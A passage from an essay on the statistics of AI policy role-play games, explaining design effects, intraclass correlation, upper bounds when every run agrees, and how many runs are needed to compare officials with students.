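Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of players by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information. For example, Shenk and colleagues had 119 players in ten runs of Viral Uplift, an average of 11.9 per run. With an assumed ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 10.9 × 0.3, or about 4.3, so the 119 players provide about as much information as 28 independent people. If half of them favoured a policy, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way, rather than the 9 points a reader might expect from 119 answers.

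Nobody seems to have published an intraclass correlation (ICC) for an AI role-play, and the effective sample size depends heavily on it. With an ICC of 0.1, the players provide as much information as 57 independent people, but with an ICC of 0.5 that falls to 18. Organisers could estimate the ICC by having players answer the same question privately before the first briefing and after the last discussion. A large rise in the ICC would show that players in the same run had drawn each other towards a shared view.

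Adding players to each group helps much less than adding runs. With an ICC of 0.3, doubling the size of each Viral Uplift committee would raise the equivalent number of independent people from 28 to 30, while doubling the number of runs would raise it to 56. Splitting the same 119 players into groups of five would make about 24 runs, equivalent to about 54 independent people if the ICC stayed the same. Schneider's crisis game used teams of about that size. However, the organiser would need more facilitators, and five people can't fill a whole cabinet.

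### What it means when every run agrees

Suppose an outcome has a probability p of occurring in any one run. The chance that it never occurs in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with never seeing the outcome is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives an upper bound of about 53% for four runs, 39% for six, 26% for ten and 7% for 43. An organiser who holds four runs without a war therefore can't rule out that the scenario leads to war half the time. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 runs.

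The same calculation applies to an outcome that occurs in every run. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players said in the second turn that cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital. If the four runs were independent, the share of similar groups that would say so could still be as low as 47%. It is probably much higher, because the scenario gives players such a good reason to cooperate, but four runs are too few to establish that on their own.

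Analysts are also more likely to find agreement between runs when they look for many themes. If each of 20 themes has a 50% chance of coming up in a run, an average of 1.25 will come up in all four runs by luck (20 ÷ 16). Smith and colleagues found more shared concerns than that, so luck probably doesn't explain all of them. Still, the most striking shared theme is weaker evidence if an analyst picks it after reading the notes than if they named it in advance.

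The 7% bound for Intelligence Rising, where no team delayed deployment at the last moment, is too low. If only 38 of the 43 games offered teams the choice of waiting, the bound rises slightly, to about 8%. The three shared facilitators matter more, because games under one facilitator may resemble each other, as players in one run do. With an ICC of 0.1 between games under the same facilitator, 38 games are worth about 18 independent ones, and the bound rises to 16%. In the extreme case, if the facilitator's manner completely determines whether teams wait, the 43 games amount to three observations and the bound is 63%.

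### Comparing two player pools

If students race in 50% of runs and officials in 75%, a study would need about 116 runs, 58 with each group, to test whether officials race more than students. That many runs would meet the usual research standards, which are an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if none exists.

| True racing rates in the two pools | Runs needed per pool |
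|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | About 390 |
| 50% and 75% | About 58 |
| 50% and 90% | About 20 |
| 25% and 75% | About 15 |

If "hundreds" is accurate, RAND has already held more than 116 runs, so a large organisation could hold the total number needed. Finding the players is harder, because 58 runs of officials with 12 people each would need 696 officials, and Robot Insurgency had 17. Extra student runs can make up for only part of the shortage. Even if researchers knew the students' racing rate exactly, they would need about 29 runs of officials to tell a rate of 75% from one of 50%.

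Small comparisons can also mislead when they find a statistically significant difference. With ten runs per pool, a study would detect a true difference between 50% and 75% only about one time in five. The observed gap would have to be at least 40 points to be significant, so any study that detected the difference would overstate it by at least 15 points.

Fewer runs are needed if observers record a graded outcome, such as the share of research effort the teams put into capability rather than safety, instead of only whether a run ended in a race. Suppose these shares follow a bell curve in each pool, and a run counts as a race when its share exceeds some cut-off. Race rates of 50% and 75% then correspond to average shares about two thirds of a standard deviation apart, and comparing the averages takes about 35 runs per pool instead of 58. If the averages are a full standard deviation apart,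 about 17 runs per pool are enough.

League and Dawson think even a well-funded series with human players couldn't cover all the experiments needed to account for players, adjudicators and rules. That seems right for the full set, but an organiser can answer a single question with far fewer runs, especially if avoidable error is reduced.

### Improvements that cost little

Coding endings more accurately may be the most cost-effective way to reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose an observer puts one run in ten in the wrong category, recording a race as cooperation or cooperation as a race. True rates of 50% and 75% would then appear as 50% and 70%, and the number of runs needed per pool would rise from 58 to 93. A second coder can catch many of these mistakes in an afternoon, while holding 35 more runs in each pool would take years.

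Each facilitator should run groups from every player pool. Suppose Anna's rulings lead to racing 15 percentage points more often than Ben's. If each of them runs half the groups in each pool, Anna's rulings raise both pools' racing rates by the same amount and don't affect the difference between them. This takes some travel and scheduling but no extra runs. It doesn't help if Anna is strict only with students, so the organiser should also compare the pools separately under each facilitator.

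Organisers can control for much of the luck in advance. They could draw up several sets of results for the rolls that occur in every run, such as the AI's goals or an American election, and use each set once with students and once with officials, so that both pools face the same luck. With only one set, the findings might hold only for an AI with those particular goals.

The last roll in Intelligence Rising needs a different solution because the teams' decisions affect its odds. The facilitator can still roll for the players' benefit, but the record should give the odds of avoiding disaster, whatever the result. Researchers could then compare the effects of the players' decisions without the noise that the roll adds.

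A ten-minute questionnaire before play about players' beliefs can reduce the number of runs needed in an experiment that randomly assigns groups to two versions of a scenario. If a group's average belief has a correlation of 0.5 with its outcome, adjusting for belief cuts that number by about a quarter. In a comparison of player pools, the same adjustment changes what is being measured. Officials may race more than students because they worry more about China, and a comparison that adjusts for that worry only shows whether officials play differently from students with the same beliefs. The results with and without the adjustment are both worth reporting.

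Scenarios need version numbers. An organiser could keep the text unchanged for a dozen runs, collect suggested improvements, and then make them all at once. Relative dates such as "15 months from now" would keep the text from going out of date, although players would still imagine the technology of their own day. When AI progress forces a bigger change, a few groups could play the old version in the same month as others play the new one. Otherwise, organisers won't be able to tell whether the results shifted because of the new text or because of recent events.

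Publishing one line about each run, including its scenario version and facilitator, would take even less work. Outsiders could then calculate the between-run variance, which the next organiser could use to decide how many runs to plan. Outsiders could also combine runs from different organisations.

Adding runs does not remove a bias that every run shares. If the scenario makes treaties look hopeless, more runs will only give a more precise estimate of how people behave in that scenario.

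### When variety matters more than repetition

Many organisers would reply that they want to discover problems a government has overlooked, not estimate a rate, and that a tenth identical run is a poor way to find them. Smith and colleagues sought a wide range of players for this reason, and League and Dawson accept that exploratory and teaching games are useful without being designed as experiments.

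Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks. If any similar group has a one in four chance of noticing this, the chance that at least one group notices is 68% with four runs and 94% with ten. After that, more runs with similar players add little. If only telecoms engineers are likely to notice, one group that includes an engineer may spot the problem even if a hundred groups of foreign policy analysts would not. For finding gaps in a plan, RAND's decision to spread 52 runs over nine scenarios makes more sense than playing one scenario 52 times.

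That defence covers claims about what could happen, for which a single run can be enough, but not claims that leaders "tend to" race or that officials are "more likely" to cooperate, which are about rates. An organiser who wants to make both kinds of claim could begin with a few very different groups and watch for a decision that divides them, such as whether to accept inspectors. The organiser could then run a short, fixed scenario about that decision with several dozen small groups of students, who are easier to recruit, and save the few available officials for the version that worked best.
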